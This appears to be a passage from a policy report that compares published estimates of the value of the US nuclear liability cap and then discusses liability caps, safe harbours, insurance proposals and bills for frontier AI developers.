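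| Yearly probability of the accident | Expected damage above the cap | Premium for one reactor alone | Premium per reactor for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $13.4 million | $348 million | $48 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.3 million | $107 million | $12 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $134,000 | $34 million | $3.6 million |

In the bottom row, the expected damage is trivial for a power company, but the premium is 27 times the expected damage for the fleet and 250 times for a single reactor. These premiums are only illustrative, because Prime Re Solutions designed the formula for much smaller amounts and no insurer has offered $133.7 billion in coverage. They still show that an operator could accept the engineers' probabilities and find full insurance very expensive.

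Insurers may charge still more because they don't know the probability. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true probability is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 92,000. A cautious insurer might set its price using 1 in 10,000 instead, which would make expected claims about nine times higher before any charge for risk.

If the operator doesn't buy insurance, the risk falls on its investors and lenders. Koplow suggests that much of the cap's value may come from cheaper capital. The developer of Calvert Cliffs 3 expected to pay 12% on debt and 18% on equity even with the cap in place. If losing the cap raised the cost of capital for a $10 billion reactor by one percentage point, the owner would pay another $100 million a year, or about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

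There is no direct evidence that the increase would be that large. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and those who own many different companies can absorb the loss of one. Lenders to a single plant are more exposed, but a severe accident might leave them unpaid even with a cap, because it would destroy the reactor. Adding this cost to the premiums in the table would count the same risk twice, since an operator that has paid an insurer to take the risk no longer needs to pay its investors for bearing it.

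Among the explanations for the industry's support for the cap, suppliers' exposure to liability has the best evidence from actual decisions, because American companies stayed out of a large market while that exposure lasted. The low cost of lobbying is enough to explain the campaigns for renewal. Neither explanation requires accidents to be more likely than engineers estimate, so the industry's support for the cap is poor evidence against low estimates of expected damage. It is better evidence that expected damage alone understates what the industry, including its suppliers, gains from the cap.

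## The estimates on one scale, and how they have been misquoted

The published estimates span five decades and three currencies. The table below converts foreign amounts to US dollars at the average exchange rate for their year, then adjusts all amounts to 2024 dollars using annual averages of the US consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U). Where an author gives no price year, the conversion starts from the year of publication. Figures in cents per kilowatt-hour are based on a 1,000-megawatt reactor producing 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

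The table includes a 1975 estimate by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO calculated what the extra insurance would cost without a cap, based on premiums at the time. It assumed that insurers would refund two-thirds of the premiums after ten years without an accident. The Safe Energy Communication Council's *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?*, a campaign fact sheet, gives the result as $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor-year in 2001 dollars, depending on whether a site had one reactor or more.

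Caps and worst cases are in the original source's currency units. Rows that begin "This report" show this report's own calculations, not published results.

| Estimate | Method | Cap | Worst case | Yearly probability | 2024 dollars per reactor-year | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denenberg, 1973 | Premiums | $560 million | $40 billion | 1 in 1,700 | $166 million | 2.1 |
| GAO, 1975 | Premiums | $560 million | Not given | Not given | $560,000–$710,000 | 0.007–0.009 |
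| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Premiums | $560 million | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $175 million | 2.2 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Premiums | $7 billion | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $64 million | 0.81 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | Premiums | $560 million | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $39 million | 0.49 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | Premiums | $7 billion | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $6.7 million | 0.09 |
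| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, Canada, 2000 | Premiums | C$75 million | C$1–100 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $1–312 million | 0.01–4.0 |
| Horst, 2006 | Premiums | $560 million | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $82,000–$697,000 | 0.001–0.009 |
| Horst, 2006 | Premiums | $7 billion | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $9,000 | 0.0001 |
| Horst, 2006 | Premiums | $560 million | $500 billion | 8 in 10 million | $3.4–14.9 million | 0.04–0.19 |
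| Horst, 2006 | Premiums | $7 billion | $500 billion | 8 in 10 million | $2.8–9.4 million | 0.04–0.12 |
| Falk, 2008 | Risk study | $10 billion | $500 billion | 3 in 100 million | $870,000 | 0.011 |
| Fiore, in Faure and Fiore, 2009 | Risk studies | €91 million | €10–100 billion | Core melt, 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $290,000–$6.7 million | 0.004–0.09 |
| Fiore, in Faure and Fiore, 2009 | Risk studies | €700 million | €10–100 billion | Core melt, 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $39,000–$5.7 million | 0.0005–0.07 |
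| Günther and colleagues, 2011, 100-year plan | Savings fund | €2.5 billion | €6,090 billion | None used | $2.2–38 billion | 28–480 |
| Laureto and Pearce, 2016, spread over 40 years | Accident record | US cap | Cost of Fukushima | Not given | $6–144 million | 0.08–1.8 |
| This report, from Falk's inputs | Risk study | $10 billion | $500 billion | 3 in 100 million | $22,000 | 0.0003 |
| This report, licence-renewal studies | Risk studies | $16.3 billion | $56.8 billion | 3 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 | $1,200–$405,000 | 0.00002–0.005 |
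| This report, large releases | Accident record | $16.3 billion | $150 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $13.4 million | 0.17 |
| This report, from the curve of Wheatley and colleagues | Accident record | $16.3 billion | $166 billion–$16.6 trillion | Set by the curve | $6–66 million | 0.08–0.84 |
| This report, highest value consistent with premiums | Premiums | $16.3 billion | $56.8 billion | 1 in 650 | $62 million | 0.79 |
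| This report, Swiss formula for the whole fleet | Premiums with loading | $16.3 billion | $150 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $3.6–48 million | 0.05–0.61 |

The table's figure based on Wheatley and colleagues is higher than the one calculated earlier because it puts the cap and the damage in the same year's prices. The table leaves out the estimates by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission and by Bizet and Lévêque, which are of the whole cost of accidents rather than the value of a cap. CE Delft's "several million euros" is too vague to convert.

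The $64 million figure is Dubin and Rothwell's estimate for the 1988 cap, adjusted only for inflation. It doesn't apply to today's higher cap or today's reactors.

In the table, Dubin and Rothwell's $64 million estimate for the 1988 cap is about 7,000 times Horst's $9,000. The misread insurance contract and the faulty curve fitting account for the whole difference.

### Changing one input at a time

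To compare the inputs themselves, suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $150 billion of off-site damage, and no other accident is large enough to matter. With a cap of $16.3 billion and no loading, the cap is worth $1.34 million per reactor-year. Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest alone. (These figures are this report's own arithmetic.)

| Input changed | Range tried | Value of the cap per reactor-year | Highest divided by lowest |
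|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $134,000–$13.4 million | 100 |
| Curve | Several accident sizes instead of one | $280,000–$4.4 million | 16 |
| Worst-case damage | $56.8 billion to $500 billion | $405,000–$4.8 million | 12 |
| Loading | None, to the Swiss formula for the whole fleet | $1.34–12 million | 9 |
| Cap | $47.8 billion down to $560 million | $1.02–1.49 million | 1.5 |

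The accident probability affects the estimates most because experts disagree about it by the largest factor. The value of the cap is proportional to this probability, so a hundredfold disagreement about it produces a hundredfold difference in the estimated value. The Canadian estimates of Heyes and Liston-Heyes show the opposite pattern only because of the faulty fit.

The estimated subsidy rises slightly more than proportionally with worst-case damage, because it counts only the damage above a fixed cap. If the worst case falls below the cap, as in the mildest licence-renewal study, the subsidy is zero.

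The curve row replaces the single accident size with a Pareto curve that stops at $150 billion. Its exponent is either 0.55, as in Wheatley and colleagues' data, or 1.24, as in Horst's corrected model. The result depends heavily on which accidents the 1 in 100,000 probability describes, the kind of distinction Denenberg got wrong. If it is the probability of a $150 billion accident, smaller accidents above the cap are more common and raise the total to $2.1 million or $4.4 million, respectively. If it is the probability of any accident that exceeds the cap, most of those accidents cost much less than $150 billion, and the total is $620,000 or $280,000.

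The size of the cap hardly matters in this example because even $47.8 billion is well below the worst case of $150 billion. It matters much more when the worst case is closer to the cap. With a worst case of $20 billion, lowering the cap from $16.3 billion to $560 million would make the subsidy five times as large. The 1988 amendments cut Dubin and Rothwell's estimate by almost two-thirds because they raised the cap to $7 billion when the assumed worst case was only $10 billion.

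Several inputs can differ at once, and their effects multiply. With a probability of 1 in a million, $56.8 billion of damage and no loading, the cap is worth $40,500 per reactor-year. With a probability of 1 in 10,000, $500 billion of damage and the Swiss loading, it is worth $173 million. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, so estimates can differ by a factor of more than 4,000 without any arithmetic error.

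### The government's $3 billion

The best-known total for the whole industry is $3.05 billion a year. It comes from *Federal Energy Subsidies* (Andersen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 1992), a review of government support for every kind of energy, produced for the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy. According to a note to the review's table, the EIA took Dubin and Rothwell's estimate for the cap after 1988, restated it as $27.7 million in 1991 dollars, and multiplied it by 110 reactors. It then divided the total by the 613 billion kilowatt-hours those reactors generated in 1991 to get half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

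The EIA therefore made no estimate of its own. Andersen and colleagues warn that their figures for regulations are "on a far less secure basis" than the rest of their work, and that they did not evaluate the methods behind those figures. An appendix to the same volume gives $26.9 million per reactor instead of $27.7 million and cites the same article.

Their table also adds the $3.05 billion to the cost of rules such as the switch to unleaded petrol, for a total of $17.94 billion. Most of those rules make energy more expensive, while the liability cap makes nuclear power cheaper, so the total combines measures with opposite effects. Earth Track's *Scope and Magnitude* criticises the EIA for leaving the cap out of its main subsidy totals.

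If the EIA had used Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction, which came out six years later, its total would have been about $310 million. Using Horst's figure, it would have been about $400,000 for the entire industry. (Both conversions are this report's own and use the EIA's adjustment for inflation.)

A 2003 fact sheet by the Safe Energy Communication Council, a coalition that included Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, cites the $3.05 billion under a heading about what government studies had determined. It then gives Dubin and Rothwell's estimate separately, as $32 million per reactor in 2001 dollars. The fact sheet mentions that the EIA relied on Dubin and Rothwell, but a hurried reader could easily count one estimate as two. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, still offers the fact sheet on its website, next to an appeal for comments on an NRC docket numbered 2025.

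### From $22 million to half the cost of a reactor

Dubin and Rothwell's estimate also came up in the Canadian court case over that country's cap. According to the transcript in Regulation, Ralph Winter testified that he and Michael Trebilcock had made no estimate for Canada. He cited the American figure of $22 million per reactor-year and said it was roughly half the capital cost of a reactor.

Half the capital cost seems far too much. At a discount rate of 5%, $22 million a year for 40 years is worth about $378 million today, by this report's arithmetic. That would be half the capital cost only if a reactor cost about $755 million, but many American reactors completed in the 1980s cost several billion dollars. The $22 million estimate was also for a $7 billion cap, whereas Canada's cap was C$75 million.

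Heyes reported the same estimate differently in his article, writing that Dubin and Rothwell's estimates "ranged up to $33 million" in 2001 dollars. That is roughly their figure for the cap after 1988. Their higher estimate, for the old cap, would be about $99 million in 2001 dollars.

### Heyes's cents per kilowatt-hour

A more serious problem appears where Heyes converts to cents. He wrote in Regulation that his and Liston-Heyes's analysis suggested a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. But their estimate for the American cap after 1988 was $2.3 million per reactor-year, and

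$2.3 million / 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours = $0.0003, or 0.03 cents

Even their $13.3 million estimate for the old cap comes to 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A subsidy of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would equal about $158 million per reactor-year.

Heyes may have calculated 0.03 cents and then read it as $0.03, which is 3 cents. He may instead have been thinking of the Canadian study, in which Heyes and Liston-Heyes reported 2.83 and 3.58 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for the most pessimistic scenarios, with C$100 billion of damage. Those scenarios concern a different country and a much lower cap.

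Heyes also gave a range he considered plausible, which the article's electronic text prints as 0.5 to 30 cents. Taken literally, this is about $39 million to $2.4 billion per reactor-year. The top is more than three times the 8.5 cents that American electricity sold for a few years later. The bottom is also odd, because it is higher than both estimates for the current cap that his article discusses, including his own.

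The range makes more sense if it contains the same hundredfold error. Corrected, it would run from 0.005 to 0.3 cents, or about $400,000 to $24 million per reactor-year. The top would be ten times his own estimate, which fits his remark in the same article that the true number might be ten times bigger. This is a guess, but it makes the range consistent with everything else he wrote about the two papers.

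### How the range entered a subsidy total

Koplow gives Heyes's range as 0.5 to 2.5 cents, but the electronic text of Heyes has 0.5 to 30. Koplow may have combined two passages, since 2.5 is the midpoint of the 2 to 3 cents that Heyes attributed to his own analysis, or the "30" may be an error. Either way, the upper end depends on a conversion that seems to be about a hundred times too high.

Koplow widened the range for his own totals to 0.1 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and cautioned that Heyes's values were indicative rather than precise. Koplow's range equaled roughly $8 million to $197 million per reactor-year at the time. Even the lower end was above Falk's and Fiore's estimates.

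The value chosen for the liability cap has a large effect on Koplow's results. He estimates that existing reactors owned by private investors receive ongoing subsidies worth 0.74 to 4.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 13% to 70% of the value of their power. The cap accounts for 2.5 of the 4.16 cents. If it were worth 0.03 cents instead, the upper total would fall to 1.69 cents by this report's calculation, or about 29% of the value of the power. His finding that past subsidies were worth more than the electricity produced doesn't depend on the cap, because it rests almost entirely on support for building the reactors.

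### What the money could buy

Once an estimate was available, Zelenika-Zovko and Pearce (2011), in *Diverting indirect subsidies from the nuclear industry to the photovoltaic industry*, compared the insurance subsidy with equivalent loan guarantees for solar panel factories. They calculated that by 2110 the solar panels would have produced 48,600 terawatt-hours more electricity than nuclear power, and that the extra electricity would be worth $5.3 trillion.

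Ending a liability cap would not free any cash, but comparing the cap with a loan guarantee is reasonable because a guarantee also costs the government nothing unless the borrower defaults. The equivalent amount of support is hard to determine because the estimates differ so widely. By this report's arithmetic, in 2001 dollars, the $33 million in Heyes's article would come to $3.4 billion a year for the 104 reactors then operating. Heyes and Liston-Heyes's estimate for the cap after 1988 would give about $390 million, and Horst's would give about $500,000, which would leave almost nothing to divert.

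Pearce wrote or co-wrote five of the works that cite Dubin and Rothwell, including his 2016 paper with Laureto. Others on the list concern nuclear power in Saudi Arabia and a comparison of solar and nuclear power in South Africa. Work on energy choices in countries with different reactors and laws has therefore cited a calculation based on American insurance prices in 1984, though a citation doesn't show that an author relied on the number.

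Supporters of nuclear power have drawn on the same line of research. The blog Atomic Insights cites a subsidy of $2.3 million per reactor per year, compares it with about $744 million in annual revenue, and concludes that the subsidy could hardly affect a plant's profits. The comparison mistakenly sets 1985 dollars against 2006 electricity prices and assumes that the reactor runs all year, although the blog says it runs 90% of the time. Correcting both errors raises the subsidy from 0.3% of revenue to 0.6%, which is still small.

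## Liability limits and insurance for frontier AI developers

As of late 2026, no American law caps the damages that a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) must pay after a catastrophe. Legislators have mostly proposed safe harbours instead of caps. These remove liability altogether for developers that meet certain conditions. A developer that has no safe harbour and loses in court owes full damages, up to its ability to pay.

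### Suing a developer under ordinary law

Most claims over harm from an AI model would rest on negligence or product liability, which are mainly matters of state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an AI bill, says that people in California are generally responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Someone suing a developer for negligence must show that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the harm. Courts tend to compare a company's behaviour with the best practices of its industry, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* If the whole industry takes the same risk, a victim may have trouble proving that any one company was negligent.

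Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries and property damage from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. But courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product, and a defect is hard to define in software that can give different answers to the same question. Neither product liability nor negligence claims usually cover purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales when a payment network fails.

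Proving causation may be the biggest obstacle to holding AI developers liable. If a criminal used a model to help break into a power company, victims would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model, although the criminal might have got the same help from a competitor's model. The developer would also argue that the criminal is to blame. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for harm caused by many interacting AI systems unless the law changes significantly, because the cause is hard to trace. Even people exposed to radiation from the Nevada bomb tests, who knew who had set off the bombs, had trouble proving what caused their cancers.

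### Safe harbours proposed in Congress and the states

The narrowest of the proposed safe harbours is in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act*, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model's training data sources, test results and limitations, and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

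Lummis's office (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, said the RISE Act doesn't create blanket immunity. That is fair, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease would normally have nothing to do with professional services. In April 2026, AIP's page on the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

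California's SB 813 began as a much broader safe harbour. Under the March 2025 version, a developer could defeat any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct, by showing that a private body approved by the state's attorney general had certified the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity discourages care and makes injured people absorb losses they aren't responsible for. It also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill.

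By May 2025 the protection had shrunk to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also titled *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), lists no liability protection. The Assembly passed the final version 67–6 and the Senate passed it 39–0, and the governor signed it on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". California therefore has neither a liability cap nor a safe harbour for certified models.

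Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is the proposal that most directly addresses catastrophic risk. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must result from somebody using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on its assessment of the model.

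This would work quite differently from a cap. The table shows what a developer would owe if it carelessly, but not recklessly, let its model cause property damage in one of these two ways. The amounts are for a case where nobody is hurt and the developer can pay. The $16 billion cap is hypothetical, and the calculations are this report's own.

| Property damage | Ordinary liability | With a $16 billion cap | Under SB 3444, conditions met |
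|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $0 |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $16 billion | $0 |

Under SB 3444, a developer facing a $0.9 billion claim would be better off if the damage were slightly greater. The bill also creates no insurance fund for victims, whereas the Price-Anderson Act gives them access to the nuclear industry's insurance pool and removes most of the operator's legal defences.

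OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying that such approaches focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems (Quartz, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable for, among other things, severe emotional distress that their models cause to children. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois has since enacted a different law, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its main new feature as a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

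### Federal bills that would override state law

Several proposals in Congress could change developers' liability indirectly by overriding state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal framework for overseeing frontier AI (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models,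 and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Congress has enacted none of these. Their effect on lawsuits would depend on the wording. A ban on state laws that target AI development might not stop a negligence suit, because negligence law applies to everyone. A clause that overrode every state-law claim about a model's design would stop one, and would give developers full immunity if Congress created no federal right to sue in its place. A federal duty of care would help victims only if they could sue for a breach.

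In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360 (*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### What insurers cover now

Trout lists the main kinds of insurance that developers already carry and that might pay for harm from a model. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance may pay if an AI agent gives a client false information or makes an unauthorised transaction. General liability insurance may pay if AI in a physical product injures someone, and some cyber policies may cover a security hole that an AI system created. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for a risk they never priced, which they call "silent" cover. Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, and courts tend to read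 ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

Insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI. In November 2025, a trade publication that Trout cites reported that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, would issue new exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found more exclusions, along with some early and inconsistent policies that cover AI explicitly. It cites a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for frontier AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of such cover by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, safety standards and catastrophe models.

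Insurance is much less likely to cover catastrophes. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of insured businesses at once. This is why even Trout and colleagues, who want more AI insurance, advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now.

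Trout asked insurers what they would charge for a policy that covered AI catastrophes. Their answers suggest that a few would sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The table compares this price with the prices of other types of cover. The prices per million are this report's own conversions, and the nuclear row uses the average premium given earlier.

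| Cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Price per $1 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cyber policy | 0.05%–0.5% | $500–$5,000 |
| Typical technology errors-and-omissions policy | 0.3%–3% | $3,000–$30,000 |
| US site with one reactor, 2025 | 0.22% | $2,200 |
| AI catastrophe policy, insurers' indications | 6%–10% | $60,000–$100,000 |

For the same amount of cover, an AI developer would pay roughly 27 to 45 times as much as a reactor operator. This ratio is based on informal indications rather than offers. Insurers also charge more for new and poorly understood risks, so the higher price doesn't mean they think an AI catastrophe is 27 to 45 times as likely.

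A few companies hold far more than $500 million of liability cover. Trout found single policies in the low billions for airlines and nuclear operators, and estimates that any company could get at most about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. A developer can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, but this only moves money within the group and doesn't increase the total that victims can collect from it.

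### Proposals modelled on nuclear liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a regime for AI that copies the main features of nuclear law. It would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only developers would be liable, without proof of fault, so companies that use a model would be protected as reactor suppliers are. The regime would cap this liability and require developers to insure it.

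Trout gives several reasons for the limit. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so victims could receive more under a cap set well above the company's means if the law also required the company to buy insurance. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. Frontier AI may also bring large benefits to people other than its developers and customers, which is a reason to keep insurance affordable. Trout also argues that raising the cap far above something like $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful.

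The bankruptcy argument is the same as Rothwell's defence of the Price-Anderson Act. It works well for a start-up whose main assets are its software and staff, but badly for Alphabet or Microsoft, whose net assets are in the hundreds of billions of dollars according to Trout's 2025 paper. A cap higher than these two companies could pay would be many times the $20 billion that insurers might cover, while a cap low enough to insure would reduce what victims could collect. The $200 billion figure is also a judgment that isn't based on data. Whether a higher cap would improve safety depends on what safety measures are available and what they cost.

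The 2025 paper turns the idea into a more specific mandate. Only the few frontier developers would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes, but each would need at least $2 billion of cover without the usual exclusions, and captive insurers would not count. Since insurers probably wouldn't sell that much voluntarily, Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if developers don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its competitors would benefit too. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, which didn't fund the paper.

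*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers for losses too large for any insurer and charge them according to risk. The old federal fee for nuclear cover, $30 per megawatt, gave operators no reason to reduce risk except by choosing a smaller reactor. AI developers would instead pay for each large training run, at a rate based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Respondents do best by answering honestly if most others do. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

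This might get honest answers, but the experts may not know the true probability, which was Heyes's complaint about nuclear insurers.

Other authors have also drawn on nuclear law. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers, OpenAI or Anthropic, suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, special liability rules, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. (Not every author endorses every recommendation.) They warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI of the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

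*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) anticipates disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. Instruments can measure a radiation release, but regulators have no comparable tool for deciding whether a model materially contributed to a cyberattack.

### Weil's case for wider liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes using lawsuits over smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate. As Trout summarises the proposal, courts would add punitive damages when the harm in a case is correlated with an uninsurable risk, as it most clearly is in a near miss.

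Suppose a certain kind of AI failure does $10 million of damage 1,000 times for every time it does $100 billion of damage. The developer could never pay for the $100 billion disaster. A court could instead add $100 million to the damages in each smaller case, and over 1,000 cases these additions would come to $100 billion. The developer would then have the same financial reason to prevent the failure as if it could pay for the disaster. (The numbers are invented for this report.)

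Trout has several objections. Such use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. There may be no smaller accidents that reliably warn of the largest ones. Judges and juries would estimate the correlation roughly and inconsistently, and developers might respond by spending more on lawyers than on safety.

The nuclear record supports the concern about estimating probabilities. After the near miss at Three Mile Island, a court applying Weil's rule would have had to estimate how likely such an accident was to cause a large release, and experts still disagree about how often large releases happen. A cap or an insurance mandate has the same problem, because someone must estimate that probability to set the premium. The proposals differ in who makes the estimate and when. Under Weil's rule, a court makes it after an accident, when there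 is more evidence but the harm has already happened.

### Doubts about regulation by insurance

Trout supports compulsory insurance partly for compensation and partly because an insurer with billions of dollars at stake should inspect its customers, set safety conditions and charge careless companies more. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that this would work for AI. Based on cyber insurers' record, they think insurers would find it very hard to tell which developers are riskier. If insurers can't tell, safer developers pay as much as careless ones and have less reason to stay safe.

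Trout accepts that pricing would be difficult but argues that insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on company size would make a developer pay more as it expanded, which could discourage it from releasing products too widely or too soon. This is a reasonable argument that insurance could limit how much AI companies deploy, but a weaker one that it would make any given model safer. Last year's insurance claims may also be a poor guide to next year's risk, because AI is changing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months.

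Another concern is that private inspection would replace public regulation, and the government would never build its own expertise. Trout grants that this danger is real but points out that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with airbags.

Much of the optimism about insurers comes from nuclear power. Trout argues that insurers price a catastrophic risk fairly well once they have recognised it, and fail badly only when they haven't thought of it, as with terrorism before 2001. Nuclear insurance is one of the main examples of success, because it has been profitable and insurers have kept supplying it. But American nuclear insurers have never had to pay for a large release of radiation, and any insurer profits from covering a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Their profits are therefore not evidence that they know how likely a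 catastrophe is, although their inspections may well have made reactors safer.

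## Valuing a cap on AI developers' liability

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a liability cap would be worth to a frontier AI developer. The methods used for reactors could in principle produce one, but most of the data they require don't exist yet for AI. All the calculations in this section are this report's own, and the examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

### What insurance prices can show

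Insurers suggested to Trout a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophe cover, which is the closest thing to a published price. A $500 million policy would then cost $30 million to $50 million a year. If all of that went to claims, the insurers would expect to pay the full amount at most once in 10 to 17 years. If they used the Swiss formula, which adds a large charge for risk, the same premiums would imply a 2.2% to 4.6% yearly probability of a full payout.

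Harm above $10 billion can't be more frequent than harm above $500 million, so each billion dollars of liability that a $10 billion cap removes is worth at most $100 million a year to the developer. A developer that could pay $500 billion would therefore gain at most $49 billion a year from the cap, and might gain almost nothing. Economists who estimated the nuclear subsidy from reactor premiums also got a wide range, but they could at least combine the premiums with an official estimate of the worst case.

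Developers expect the gap in cover to persist. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Catastrophe bonds might one day price larger losses, since investors would demand a higher return if they thought a disaster more likely. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because developers know far more about their models than investors do and somebody would have to measure the risk before selling the bond. Nobody has agreed on what would trigger payment, either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that an outage at an AI provider, or its decision to withdraw a model, may not closely match what insured businesses lose.

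### Engineering models of AI accidents

The nearest equivalent to a reactor risk study is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates how much economic damage criminals will do each year with help from AI. In outline, the calculation for each type of attack is

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

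Experts estimate how much an AI model would raise each factor, given evidence such as its scores on hacking tests. A computer then samples many times from the experts' ranges, much as in the NRC's reactor study. Unlike that study, this one starts with deliberate attacks.

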